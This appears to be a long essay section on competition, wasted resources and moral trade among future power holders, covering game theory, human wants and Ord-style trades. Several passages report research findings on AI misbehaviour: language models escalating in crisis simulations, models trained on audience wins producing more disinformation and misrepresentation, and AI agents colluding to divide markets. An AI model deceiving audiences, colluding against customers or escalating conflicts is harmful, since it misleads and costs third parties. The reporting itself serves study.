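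In an earlier study, from 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate in simpler conflict scenarios. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive. Newer models still tend to escalate, but in Payne's games this tendency varied a lot between models and with the wording of the task.

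### Competing for customers, votes and attention

Competition can also change a model's behaviour through training, much as selection models predict for values. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which wrote sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. For each task, El and Zou used 1,024 real products, candidates or news stories for training and another 1,024 for testing.

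A simulated audience of 20 characters, played by GPT-4o-mini, compared two messages at a time and chose the one it preferred. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning messages. In one version, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

Training made the messages only slightly more successful. Qwen's largest gain was on social media, where the trained version won 57.5% of comparisons with the untrained one. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%).

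The share of messages with false or inflammatory content also rose in most cases, even when the models were told to be truthful. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, populist rhetoric in its campaign messages from 26.7% to about 30%, and misrepresentation in its sales pitches from 0.9% to at most 1.4%. But disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell from 7.8% to 5.5% after the same training.

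Since one side's win is the other's loss, two rivals who both train this way are back at even odds, but any extra disinformation remains and harms the audience. This is the same trap as an arms race, except that the harm falls mainly on third parties and comes from lower-quality output rather than used-up resources.

The experiment shows that selection for success can make a model less honest without anybody asking for it. It is much weaker evidence of how far the process would go, because the models were small, the training was brief, and most of the harmful behaviour remained rare. The experiment also left out consequences that might discourage dishonesty, such as customers complaining or suing and voters no longer believing a candidate who had lied before.

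### AI agents with a shared resource

The best-known test of AI agents with a shared resource is GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a version in which agents play fishermen who decide each month how much to catch and then discuss the results freely. The game ends after 12 months, or earlier if the fish run out.

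Most groups in the original test failed to preserve the resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to poor reasoning about long-term consequences. When researchers in 2025 had agents explicitly consider the future effects of their choices, the agents managed shared resources better. This suggests that many of the early failures came from mistakes rather than greed, and that more capable models could avoid them.

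Larger groups have less room for error than one might think. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) uses a resource game with simple rules. Each agent can cooperate by taking half of an equal share of the stock, or defect by taking all of that share. What remains then regrows. If c is the fraction of agents who cooperate and s is the stock as a fraction of its maximum, the stock in the next round is

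**1.5cs − 0.5c²s²**

If everybody cooperates, the stock stays full. It settles at 86% of its maximum if 90% cooperate, and at only 20% if 70% do. If two-thirds or fewer cooperate, the stock shrinks towards zero, and if nobody does, it is gone in a single round.

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) finds systematic differences in how altruistic and cooperative agents are, depending on which model runs them. Most of these tests give every agent the same rights to the resource, and many use one model for the whole group, whereas holders of advanced AI would probably differ more from one another.

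Cooperation among AI agents can harm others. According to *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), AI agents in simulated markets can collude or divide a market among themselves without being instructed to. Sellers that do this waste less on competition, but their customers pay higher prices.

### AI agents in bargaining games and auctions

Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, reviewed 15 comparisons of people and language models in games of strategy. In games where one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can accept or reject the offer, and rejection leaves both with nothing, the models generally made more equal offers than people and rejected fewer unfair ones. When two players each had one chance to cooperate or betray the other, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people.

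This generosity may fade as agents get better at reasoning. One of the studies in Teo's review found that agents with better reasoning behaved more like the selfish players in theory than like people. Something similar happens in auctions. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and Jiang, 2025) examined auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. People bid too much in these auctions, but most of the models that departed from the theory bid too little. A model with extended reasoning bid almost exactly the equilibrium amount when each bidder knew what the item was worth to them.

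If AI agents did the same in Tullock's contest, two of them would waste half the prize, which is still a large loss but less than the 86% that the median study implies for people. When Teo wrote in May 2026, nobody had published a comparison of people and AI agents in such contests. Payne's results are a reason for caution, since models that bargain politely over small sums can still escalate when prompted to act as national leaders. Many of the studies in Teo's review also used models that are now several generations old.

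### Agreement and conflict with theory

Contest theory is better at predicting whether people will bid more or less than at predicting how much they will bid. Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, finds that most predicted effects appear in laboratory experiments despite the overbidding. For example, people bid more when the prize is larger, and weaker players get discouraged. So a rule that reduces waste in theory will probably reduce it among people too, though from a higher starting level.

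The clearest conflict is over unenforced promises. People use them to preserve shared resources and to reduce spending in contests, although selfish players should ignore them. The early AI agents in GovSim could also talk to each other, but most of their groups still failed to preserve the shared resource. It is uncertain whether newer agents would do better, and an agent that reasons its way to the selfish equilibrium might do worse than students who keep their word.

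Both people and AI agents sometimes refuse settlements that would leave them better off, but apparently in different situations. Students reject fairly large offers out of pride or resentment. Language models reject unfair offers less often than people do in simple bargaining, yet the ones Payne tested never made even a symbolic concession in a crisis. Neither pattern fits the theoretical models of bargaining.

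AI agents might also be able to prove to a rival how they will act, which students can't do. None of the AI experiments described here gave them that ability. Payne's leaders could only announce intentions, and GovSim's fishermen could only talk. This may change soon, as *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) cites a new benchmark, CoopEval, for testing mechanisms that sustain cooperation among AI agents. When Kimbrough and Sheremeta enforced offers, all the remaining waste came from rejected offers. AI agents that could make binding promises and turned down fewer reasonable offers might avoid nearly all of the waste.

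## Which values lose when resources are wasted

If rivals waste resources, some will mind far more than others. Suppose there are a billion galaxies and a race wastes half of them. A power holder who wants as many happy lives as possible loses half of those lives, but one who wants a single galaxy for a peaceful society can still have it. If people want many power holders mainly to protect modest values like this, even enormous waste cancels little of the benefit of having many.

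### The same loss by different values

For resource-linear values, value is simply proportional to resources. A convenient formula for satiable values is

**v = R / (R + K)**

R is the amount of resources, and K is the amount needed to produce half of the maximum possible value. If K is one galaxy, nine galaxies produce 90% of that maximum and 99 produce 99%. The table shows how much value a holder loses when its holdings fall from a billion galaxies to half a billion.

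| What the holder values | Share of value lost |
|---|---|
| Resources without limit (linear) | 50% |
| Satiable, with K = one billion galaxies | 33% |
| Satiable, with K = one galaxy | 0.0000001% |
| A project that needs at least 400 million galaxies | 0% |
| A project that needs at least 600 million galaxies | 100% |

A holder with satiable values loses little from waste only while it owns far more than K. If K is one galaxy and the holder owns one galaxy, losing half of it reduces the value by a third.

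Someone whose values require a minimum amount of resources can become reckless. If they have 500 million galaxies and their project needs 600 million, they would stake everything on a 1% chance of getting the rest, because anything short of 600 million is worth nothing to them. Someone who wants space left untouched hardly cares how much settlers waste in racing for it, because settlers who use only 1% of every galaxy still spoil all of them.

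Satiable and linear holders also disagree about how much waste to accept for safety. Suppose an agreement would raise S, the chance of avoiding a conflict that leaves almost nothing, from 90% to 91%. A linear holder with a billion galaxies would give up at most 1.1% of them for that. A satiable holder with the same billion galaxies and K = one galaxy would give up all but 90.

### Why a limit on value may not make it easy to satisfy

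In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill ask which moral views would rate a wide range of futures as nearly ideal. They give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1, so a future worth 0.5 is as good as a coin toss between extinction and the best feasible future. They call any future worth more than 0.5 "mostly great". A moral view is *easygoing* if a mostly great future, by its standards, is likely even when nobody seriously aims for the best, and *fussy* if such a future is very unlikely under those conditions.

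On linear views, most futures fall far short of the best feasible one. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so a society that made ideal use of only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill also think the best uses of resources produce far more value than almost all others. They mention a survey in which over half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence about the distant future. But if they are right, poor use of resources may lose more value than waste does on a linear view. If holders get only 1% of the possible value out of each galaxy, wasting half of the galaxies lowers the total from 1% of the value of the best feasible future to 0.5%.

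Views that put an upper limit on value can be fussy too. If the limit applies to the whole universe, the value humanity can add depends on how much good already exists elsewhere. Suppose distant aliens already make good use of a trillion galaxies, and K is still one galaxy. Humanity can then add only a tiny amount of value, but that amount is almost proportional to the resources it uses. If humanity has a billion galaxies and wastes half of them, it loses 49.98% of the value it could have added, nearly the same as the 50% it would lose on a linear view.

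A limit could instead apply only to the difference that humanity makes. Such a view may still count good and bad things separately, with an upper limit of 1 and a lower limit of −1. If a happy society around one star gets halfway to the upper limit, an equally miserable society around one star gets halfway to the lower limit. A future with happy societies around all but one of the roughly 10²² stars within reach, and misery around that one, scores only about 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Burning half of the stars as fuel would therefore barely lower the score, while a war that left a single star system in lasting misery would cut it by about half.

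A view avoids both problems if it counts only the difference humanity makes and subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that this view is easygoing but find it implausible. Suppose the misery in a million galaxies exactly cancels the happiness in others. On this view, adding one happy society around a single star would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one.

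"No Easy Eutopia" concludes that few plausible moral views are easygoing, meaning that a wide range of futures would satisfy them. But power holders act on what they want, whether or not philosophers find those wants plausible. Someone who just wants a pleasant galaxy to live in will be easy to satisfy even if every satiable theory of morality is wrong.

### Is the correct moral view linear?

A linear view is attractive mainly because it makes the value of what happens in one place independent of what exists elsewhere. On the satiable view with K = one galaxy, the first galaxy of happy people adds half of all possible value. The billionth adds about 10⁻¹⁸ of it, although the people there are just as happy. It seems odd that their lives count for so little because other people, whom they will never meet, are happy too.

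The main objection to linear views is that they favour extreme gambles. Suppose humanity could guarantee a future in which a hundred billion people at a time live free and happy lives in the solar system. The alternative is a 0.001% chance of the best possible use of 20 billion galaxies, with extinction otherwise. On average the gamble yields 200,000 galaxies put to their best use, so a linear view rates it far above the safe option. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that someone could rate the gamble higher and still think it wrong to take it. Many people would still find the rating itself hard to accept.

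The answer also depends on population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes. If only total wellbeing matters, twice the resources can support twice as many happy people, which is twice as good. If average wellbeing matters as well, adding more people with equally good lives adds less value. Even people who care only about total wellbeing might see diminishing returns in practice. For example, if some physical process could create infinite value, they would try the most promising methods first, and each further attempt would add less to the chance of success.

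### How much people say they want

Economics textbooks often state that human wants are unlimited. The psychologists Paul Bain and Renata Bongiorno and their colleagues tested this by surveying about 8,000 people in 33 countries. They asked people to imagine their "absolutely ideal life" and choose a prize in a hypothetical lottery (Bain 2022, *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?*). The prizes increased tenfold at each step, from $10,000 to $100 billion, which would have made the winner the richest person in the world. The odds were the same for every prize, so choosing a smaller one did not improve a person's chance of winning.

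According to Bath Spa University's *Who wants to be a billionaire?* (2022), in 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less. In India and Russia, most chose $1 million or less. The share who chose the top prize ranged from 8% to 39% across countries. It was more popular among younger people and in countries that accept inequality and emphasise group life, though China was an exception. People who chose it were more likely to say they would use the money to help others, but when they ranked their values, they put no more weight on helping others than anyone else did.

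Most people therefore seem satiable, but the minority matters more for total demand. If 80 people want $10 million each and 20 want $100 billion each, the 20 account for 99.96% of the total. The survey also can't show how many people in this minority have truly linear preferences, because someone who picks $100 billion might be content with $1 trillion, which is tiny compared with the resources of a galaxy.

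The modest answers are puzzling too. A person with no use for more than $1 million could have taken $100 billion at the same odds and given the rest away. Perhaps the people who gave these answers saw drawbacks in great wealth, or thought the question was about how much they needed.

Some economists replied that older evidence already showed that wants are insatiable. Richard Easterlin had used a large American survey from 1975 to 1991, which asked people which of ten goods, such as a second car or a vacation home, they had and which they wanted. He concluded that wants rise with income, so the gap between what people have and what they want stays at about two goods. Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people’s economic wants insatiable?*, reanalysed the answers of all 11,865 people instead of selected groups. About a third had no unfulfilled wants, and people with higher incomes had fewer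 on average.

Journal reviewers objected that ten goods can't cover everything people want. Bain, in *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, replies that the same list was good enough for Easterlin's conclusion. He adds that only about half the respondents said they wanted a lot of money or a job that paid much more than average. The reviewers still have a point, since a rich person who owns all ten may want something that isn't on the list.

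People also seem to want only a limited amount of things other than money. *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* reports a survey of 13,000 people in 49 countries, in which only about 15% named the greatest possible happiness as their ideal. About a quarter were below the maximum but did not want to be happier. The blogger nablatheta paid for polls of Americans, described in *My hobby*, in which only 39% thought it would be good if everyone earned ten times as much, while 19% were opposed. Small changes in wording can shift such results a lot, and the blogger could not name the polling company.

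None of these surveys asked what people want done with distant galaxies, so the closest evidence is attitudes to future populations. *The long term future*, an attitude survey, found that many people prefer smaller populations, which suggests that they would not value each new galaxy of people as much as the last. Respondents also agreed more strongly with the claim that people on the other side of the planet matter equally than with the same claim about people in the distant future.

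The Center for Reducing Suffering, an advocacy group, cites other survey findings in *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* to argue that people think preventing a very large unhappy population is more important than creating a very large happy one. If so, they would mind the misery a war causes much more than the resources it wastes. But the findings are about populations of billions and may not hold for trillions.

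### Whether wants would grow

These answers come from people who own almost nothing by the standards of a spacefaring civilisation. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that as people get richer, they shift their spending to the wants that are slowest to be satisfied. Suppose another dollar of personal spending is worth 1/c to someone who already spends c dollars on themselves, while another dollar for a cause they care about is always worth one ten-millionth. They will spend their first $10 million on themselves and everything beyond that on the cause, so they give nothing if they have $1 million and 99% if they have $1 billion. Asking people about their ideal life might therefore reveal only the wants that are easy to satisfy.

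People's unlimited wants might also be selfish, such as owning galaxies as collector's items or having as many happy copies of themselves as possible. Great wealth does not obviously lead to charity today. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income.

Technology could also give people new ways to use resources for themselves. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* argues that luxuries soon lose their appeal but extra years of life may not. A thousand galaxies could keep a mind running for about a thousand times as long as one could. In nablatheta's polls, 66% of Americans said they would choose to live forever in perfect health if they could change their minds later.

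Wanting to live forever does not make someone's values linear, however. A person who valued every year equally would give up a guaranteed billion years for a coin toss between three billion years and immediate death. Many people who want to live forever would presumably refuse that trade.

Wants change with circumstances. In the American survey, the share of people who wanted wealth rose between the 1970s and the 1990s. Bain links this to cuts in public services that left people more dependent on their own money, though the timing alone can't prove it. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people who reach a nearly ideal society would reset their expectations and see room for improvement again. But they also expect that people could redesign their preferences, and some might choose to be content with little.

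More people might adopt linear values after reflecting with the help of advanced AI, if they found the arguments for those values convincing. Forethought has roughly guessed how common altruists would be among people with linear preferences. If all altruists have linear preferences, that guess implies that about a tenth of all people would have roughly linear preferences of some kind, though no survey evidence supports this figure.

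### Competing for status

Some people want more than others have, no matter how much that is. Forethought gives the example of someone who wants more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival has. No fixed number can satisfy this person, because the rival can always build another one.

In Wei Dai's two-galaxy model, the amount wasted depends on what the players value. Players who want as many galaxies as possible each burn half of what they start with, which wastes 25% of all resources. If each player instead cares only about its share of whatever is left at the end, taking part of the new galaxy helps it twice, because it gains and its rival loses. In equilibrium, both then burn everything they started with, and the waste rises to 50%. Each still owns half of what remains, the same share as if neither had burned anything.

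By this standard, status seekers therefore lose nothing when everyone wastes equally, so they have little reason to sign a treaty against waste. People whose other wants are easy to satisfy could be especially wasteful, since they have no better use for their spare galaxies. In Sheremeta's experiment, students paid to compete for a worthless prize, which suggests that the desire to win can persist when there is nothing else to gain. But people also compete for status through chess, scholarship and art, which need few resources. It is hard to predict whether owners of galaxies would compare their territory or something that uses fewer resources.

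### Who races and who pays

Satiable values alone don't keep a holder out of a race. Under the formula R/(R + K), more resources are always slightly better. If burning a quarter of a galaxy leaves a holder with more resources in the end, and nothing else is at stake, the holder should burn it whether its values are satiable or linear.

Linear and satiable values lead to different choices when racing is dangerous. Suppose a holder with half a billion galaxies could double them by racing, at some risk of losing everything. If its values are linear, it should accept a risk of up to 50%. If they are satiable with K = one galaxy, it should refuse any risk above about one in a billion. A satiable holder gains so little from more galaxies that it may also stay out for smaller reasons, such as a dislike of violence or a wish to start enjoying its galaxies now. These reasons don't weaken as the holder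 gets richer. It therefore has little at stake in the contest, and unequal stakes reduce spending in Tullock's model.

If there are no status seekers, the amount of waste depends mainly on how many holders are linear. Suppose there are a hundred power holders, and all the satiable ones stay out of a raffle-like contest for unclaimed galaxies. A single linear holder would have no competitors, but ten could together use up resources worth 90% of the prize, if they have that much.

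The ten linear holders also bear nearly all of the loss. The 90 satiable holders still have almost everything they want, as long as each can keep a few galaxies safe. That may be difficult, because a linear rival wants those galaxies too. But the linear holders have the most to gain from ending the race, except for locusts, who like racing. If the correct moral view is linear, the waste is also a great moral loss, even if no power holder accepts that view.

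### Choosing under uncertainty

Someone may have to choose while unsure whether value is linear or satiable. Suppose that keeping the present power holders gives S = 0.9 and wastes 20% of all resources, while a plan to force them under one authority would prevent all the waste but lower S to 0.84. Set the best feasible future at 1 on both views, and ignore any difference in how well the resources are used. The plan is better on the linear view, at 0.84 against 0.72, but worse on the satiable view, at 0.84 against 0.9. Someone who thinks the two views equally likely might average them, which gives 0.84 for the plan and 0.81 for keeping the present power holders.

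That average assumes that the best future matters equally on both views, and Moorhouse and MacAskill argue against this. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. If the best feasible future always has a value of 1 on each view, this discovery would have cut the linear view's influence over any smaller choice to less than a billionth of its previous level. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this absurd. The methods they consider more plausible give the linear view more influence, at least when every option is better than extinction.

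But they also mention that the linear view might deserve little weight in this world, because someone who held it before knowing what the world is like would care most about possible worlds where far more value is within reach. In the example, the plan is better only if the linear view gets more than half as much weight as the satiable one.

Someone who can't settle on a weight can still favour measures that reduce waste without adding danger, such as agreed borders and reliable inspection. These measures save a great deal of value on the linear view and sacrifice almost none on the satiable view. Forcing rivals under one authority is harder to justify, because a small error in the estimate of S could reverse the result.

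## What trade between different values can win back

Waste leaves power holders with fewer resources, but trade can help them get more value from what remains. Someone who wants animals to be happy gains when a neighbour agrees to treat animals well, even if the neighbour keeps all the land. The gains from such deals therefore partly determine how much waste a world with many values can absorb.

*Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) defines this kind of exchange as trade "made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". In its main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty but eats meat because it is convenient. He agrees to become a vegetarian if she gives 1% of her income to the poor. Each gives up something minor for something they care about a lot, without changing the other's mind. Suppose Paul's new diet is worth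 10 to Victoria and giving the money is a loss of 3, while her donation is worth 8 to Paul and giving up meat is a loss of 2. By their own measures, she gains 7 and he gains 6.

People with opposed views can trade too. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Their donations would roughly cancel out, so they agree to give all $2,000 to Oxfam, which both support. The deal can work even if each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's. Each would then expect the original donations to have the same effect as a single $500 donation to their own side, so the deal is better for both if each values a dollar to Oxfam more than 25 cents to their own side's campaign.

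Ord considers lack of trust the main practical obstacle to such deals. Victoria can't easily check what Paul eats. They could inspect each other's records once a year, or each put down a deposit that they lose if they cheat. It is harder to know what would have happened without the deal, since Paul might have given up meat anyway. Someone who sees nothing wrong with eating meat might even start in the hope of being paid to stop. Ord thinks people would stop making offers if they believed that doing so did more harm than good. He also accepts that a deal can make things worse by the values of people outside it.

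Strong moral motives don't guarantee honesty. Ord points out that under most forms of consequentialism, which judge acts by their results, a trader should break a deal if nobody could enforce it and cheating would not hurt the trader's reputation. Someone with a rigid rule against breaking promises may be a better trading partner.

### Swapped votes and cancelled donations

In the 2000 US presidential election, websites matched some supporters of the minor candidate Ralph Nader in closely contested states with Al Gore supporters in states where the result was not in doubt. These Nader supporters preferred Gore to George W. Bush. Each voter in a pair promised to vote for the other's candidate. Several sites closed for fear of prosecution. JURIST's *US appeals court rules California wrong to shut down 2000 vote-swapping websites* (2007) reports that the sites had repeatedly warned users about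 possible fraud.

Coppock (2018), in *A Field Experimental Test of Vote Swapping*, tested whether promises to swap votes change how people vote. In 2016, a swapping site tried to match 4,000 supporters of minor candidates in close states with partners elsewhere, and left another 500 unmatched. In the first group, 57% said they voted for Hillary Clinton, compared with 25% in the second. Coppock had expected little effect, reasoning that people willing to vote for Clinton as part of a swap would probably have voted for her anyway. Nothing enforced the promises, and only 54% of respondents thought that people on such sites could be trusted.

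Only 218 of the 4,500 people answered the survey, and those who kept their promises may have been more willing to reply. The survey also left out their partners in the safe states, so it can't show whether both sides kept the deal. The numbers were also small. *Vote Pairing is a Cost-Effective Political Intervention* reports that another site in 2016 had 2,319 accounts and matched 610 people, which produced an estimated 132 votes for Clinton in close states. Vote swapping has continued, though, and Swap My Vote ran in the 2024 British general election.

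Matched donations have had more legal trouble. A company called Repledge wanted to match donations from supporters of opposing candidates and send the matched amounts to charity. In 2012 the US Federal Election Commission could not find the four votes needed to approve the plan (*Advisory opinion request 2012-08*), but in 2015 it allowed a version for the 2016 election (*AO 2015-08*). If donors pledge $1,000 to candidate X and $700 to candidate Y, charities get $1,400 and X gets $300. X keeps the same $300 lead in funding, but the campaigns no longer spend that $1,400 opposing each other.

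Legal approval doesn't solve the problem of knowing what people would otherwise have done. Suppose a supporter of X who cares more about charity pledges $100 to Y. Charities then get $200 more, and X gets only $200. The other supporters of X have given up $100 to cancel a donation that Y would never have received.

### Three deals between two power holders

Suppose two power holders with linear values each own half of all resources, and neither values what the other would do with its half. Without trade or waste, each gets 0.5 of the value it could get from owning everything. Now suppose they find a shared use that is worth 80% of the ideal by both their standards. For example, if one cares only about happiness and the other only about wisdom, they might create a society that is both very happy and very wise. If they devote all resources to the shared use, each gets 0.8. Even if they lost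 37.5% of all resources, each would still get 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5, the same as without trade or waste.

One holder might care only about the Milky Way while another wants as many galaxies as possible, wherever they are. If they split every galaxy equally, each gets half of what it wants. If the first takes the Milky Way and the second takes the other 20 billion or so galaxies within reach, both get almost everything they want. The second could lose nearly half of its galaxies and still be better off than under the equal split.

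Now suppose both holders have linear values and the best shared use is worth only 40% of the ideal to each. Each does better by keeping its own half, so they have no reason to trade.

| Case | Value to each without trade | Value to each with trade | Loss of resources that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared use worth 80% to both | 0.5 | 0.8 | 37.5% |
| One wants nearby resources, the other distant ones | 0.5 | Almost 1 | Almost 50% of the distant resources |
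| Shared use worth 40% to both | 0.5 | 0.5 | None |

A coin toss to decide which holder rules everything would also be worth 0.5 to each. The first two cases therefore show how much could be wasted in a world with two power holders before both would prefer a coin toss that leaves a single peaceful ruler.

Values that look similar can be the hardest to combine. In an example from Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, two people want the universe to be full of worship but disagree about which god. Each could gain more by trading with an environmentalist than with the other believer.

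Ord mentions a possible exception for one-off choices where two sides would achieve more by working together on either side's project than by working separately. They can then toss a coin and both work on the winner's project. This might apply to the black holes described earlier, whose capacity to absorb disorder grows with the square of their mass. Two holders with half the mass each would each get a quarter of the capacity of a single black hole containing all of it. If they tossed a coin for that single black hole instead, each would get half its capacity on average.

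With two linear values, trade can at most double what each side gets. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) adds that a hundredfold gain would require a single use of resources that is close to ideal for a hundred different values, and that such a use probably doesn't exist in most cases.

### How far trade could take the future

In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether trade could produce a mostly great future, meaning one worth more than half as much as the best feasible future. They suppose that only a minority of people, perhaps as few as one in a million, hold the correct moral view and want to act on it. If most people want a pleasant society in the Milky Way, this minority could trade its claims there for distant galaxies. Advanced AI might help by finding such deals, lowering their costs and making contracts unbreakable. Groups could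 also trade because they differ in patience or attitude to risk.

Their conclusions depend on what the correct moral view is and whether anyone carries out threats:

| The correct moral view | Some threats carried out | No threats carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Has an upper limit, subtracts bad from good, and doesn't give bad much more weight | Mostly great future likely | Likely |
| The same, but gives bad much more weight | Unlikely | Likely |
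| Has an upper limit, and counts good and bad separately | Unlikely, and possibly worse than nothing | Likely |
| Linear | Unlikely, unless its aims fit unusually well with other people's | Unlikely, with the same exception |

Holders of linear values therefore lose the most from waste and probably gain the least from this kind of trade. Holders of satiable values gain a great deal from it but were never at much risk from waste. Since the gains mostly go to those who lose little, they do not compensate holders of linear values.

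Linear holders would also compete with each other for the distant galaxies. Forethought roughly guesses that altruists would be ten times as common among people with nearly linear preferences as among people in general. So if one person in 100 were an altruist, about one linear holder in ten would be. If these altruists got a tenth of those galaxies and could not trade for more, they would achieve only about a tenth of the possible value, even if they agreed perfectly. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill estimates that the future is worth 5–10% of the best one if humanity survives, leaving aside the risk of enormous suffering.

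Some obstacles to trade come from who holds power and how they use it, rather than from values or waste. If a few people hold all the power, the correct view may have no supporters among them. A majority could also ban something that a minority would have paid a lot to keep legal. MacAskill compares this to the bans on MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries, which someone who values only pleasure might see as bans on the best things money can buy.

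### Threats

A party can also demand resources by threatening to do something the other side hates. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could offer to treat her animals better in return for payment, which is moral trade. Or she could threaten to breed animals and mistreat them unless Bob pays. If Bob pays, he loses resources to someone who did nothing useful for them. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. Either way, he would probably prefer that Alice had never existed.

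A small number of threats could cancel a large gain from trade. Return to the two holders whose shared use is worth 80% to each, and suppose that one unit of resources spent on cruelty is as bad, by one holder's values, as ten units put to ideal use are good. If the parties spend a fraction t of all resources on carrying out threats, that holder gets

**0.8 × (1 − t) − 10t**

This falls below 0.5 once t exceeds about 2.8%. Waste would have to use up 37.5% of resources to do the same damage. The factor of ten is invented, but the comparison shows why someone who gives suffering great weight might fear a world where power holders bargain more than a wasteful one.

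Extortion can also cause harm when nobody carries out a threat. Forethought points out that people with the correct moral values may be less willing to threaten others, so they could gradually lose resources to those without such scruples. A law against threats might help, but it is unclear whether all parties would accept one or whether it would last. Published research on the problem is scarce, partly because writing about threats might encourage people to make them.

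### Goods that everyone values a little

Trade can produce much larger gains if people with different priorities also share some weak ones. Christiano calls the things they share moral public goods. *Moral public goods* describes an imaginary kingdom of a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble is 10,000 times as rich as a peasant and cares as much about their own welfare as about that of all the peasants together. A coin matters 10,000 times as much to a peasant as to a noble, but each noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about themselves, so giving a coin away is worth only a hundredth as much to the noble as keeping it. If all thousand nobles give a coin, however, each values the result ten times as much as the coin they gave up. They would therefore all vote for a tax, even though none would donate alone.

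Forethought expresses the condition with a simple formula for the value each person gets:

**u = x + m × y**

Here x is spending on the person's private goal, y is everyone's total spending on the shared good, and m is how much the person values a dollar of the second compared with a dollar of the first. If N people each move a dollar to the shared good, each loses 1 and gains mN, so the deal pays when

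**N ≥ 1/m**

Suppose a million people each own a galaxy. They can fill it with copies of themselves, which nobody else values, or with happy societies, which everybody values. If each person values a galaxy of their own copies 1,000 times as much as a galaxy of happy societies (m = 0.001), an agreement to all build happy societies needs at least 1,000 people to break even. With a million, it makes the outcome 1,000 times as good by everyone's standards, so they could lose up to 99.9% of their resources and be no worse off than without the agreement. A dictator with the same preferences would fill every galaxy with copies of themselves.

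These gains are possible even when all values are linear, but everyone has a reason to let others pay. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs fails if one person refuses or makes a mistake. If only 90% need to sign, each person may hope that enough others will. Forethought models the 90% contract for 1,000 people with m = 0.01. If the contract takes effect, each signer pays $1 and receives shared goods worth $9 to them, but this happens only about 33% of the time. For 100 million people with m = 0.00001, the benefit is $900 for each dollar paid, but the chance of success is 0.001%.

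Even perfect knowledge of each other's values might not get shared goods funded, because people who expect a contract could change their own values beforehand so that they no longer want the good, and leave others to pay. Forethought therefore favours distributing power widely under governments that can tax. If people cannot coordinate, wide distribution may be worse for shared goods than dictatorship. Suppose everyone wants $1 million for themselves and would give the rest to a shared good. A single owner of $1 billion would give $999 million, but if 1,000 people owned it equally, each would keep their $1 million and give nothing.

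People might avoid free-riding without a contract if they treat their own choice as evidence of what similar minds elsewhere will choose, because they then can't expect others to contribute while they refuse. This depends on a disputed theory of rational choice and on how similar the minds are.

People may also want the wrong shared goods, or not want them enough. A nationalist who values national benefits 100 times as much as global ones would rather make a deal with a billion compatriots than with ten billion people worldwide. A commenter on Christiano's post doubts that donors mainly want to end poverty, because countries have tried less hard to coordinate foreign aid than arms control or pollution, though the commenter later acknowledged forgetting the World Bank. Forethought concedes that people today rarely give more when they learn that a charity achieves more per dollar. If they always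 spend the same share of their income on others, a deal that makes shared goods cheaper won't lead them to spend more.

### Hidden values and distant partners

Even perfect contracts cannot guarantee that every worthwhile deal happens, because each side can gain by misstating how much the deal is worth to it. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation of an item, when either might value it more. They proved that no voluntary arrangement can ensure every beneficial sale unless an outsider subsidises it.

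In the standard example, the buyer's and seller's valuations are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best possible arrangement completes a sale only if the buyer values the item at least 0.25 more than the seller does. About 44% of worthwhile sales fail, but these have the smallest gains, so the parties lose only about 16% of the total possible gain. Hidden values are therefore a bigger problem for modest moral trades than for enormous ones. In the Milky Way case, both holders gain from the exchange even if neither knows exactly how much the other wants it.

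Distance creates another problem because it delays the discovery of cheating. If the two holders in the first example agree on the shared use, one could secretly switch its half to its own ideal use. It would then get 0.9, with 0.5 from its own half and 0.4 from its partner's. The honest partner would get only 0.4, less than without a deal. Paul and Victoria can check on each other every year, but a holder a billion light years away would discover the cheating a billion years late.

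The parties would need to make such promises binding before they separate. Forethought suggests that before power holders let anyone who might destroy a lot of value leave the solar system, they could demand verifiable commitments from them. They might also verify commitments to trades by inspecting each other's probes before launch. Dividing territory requires less trust than agreeing on a shared use, because afterwards each side only has to leave the other's galaxies alone.

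### Whether waste and trade occur together

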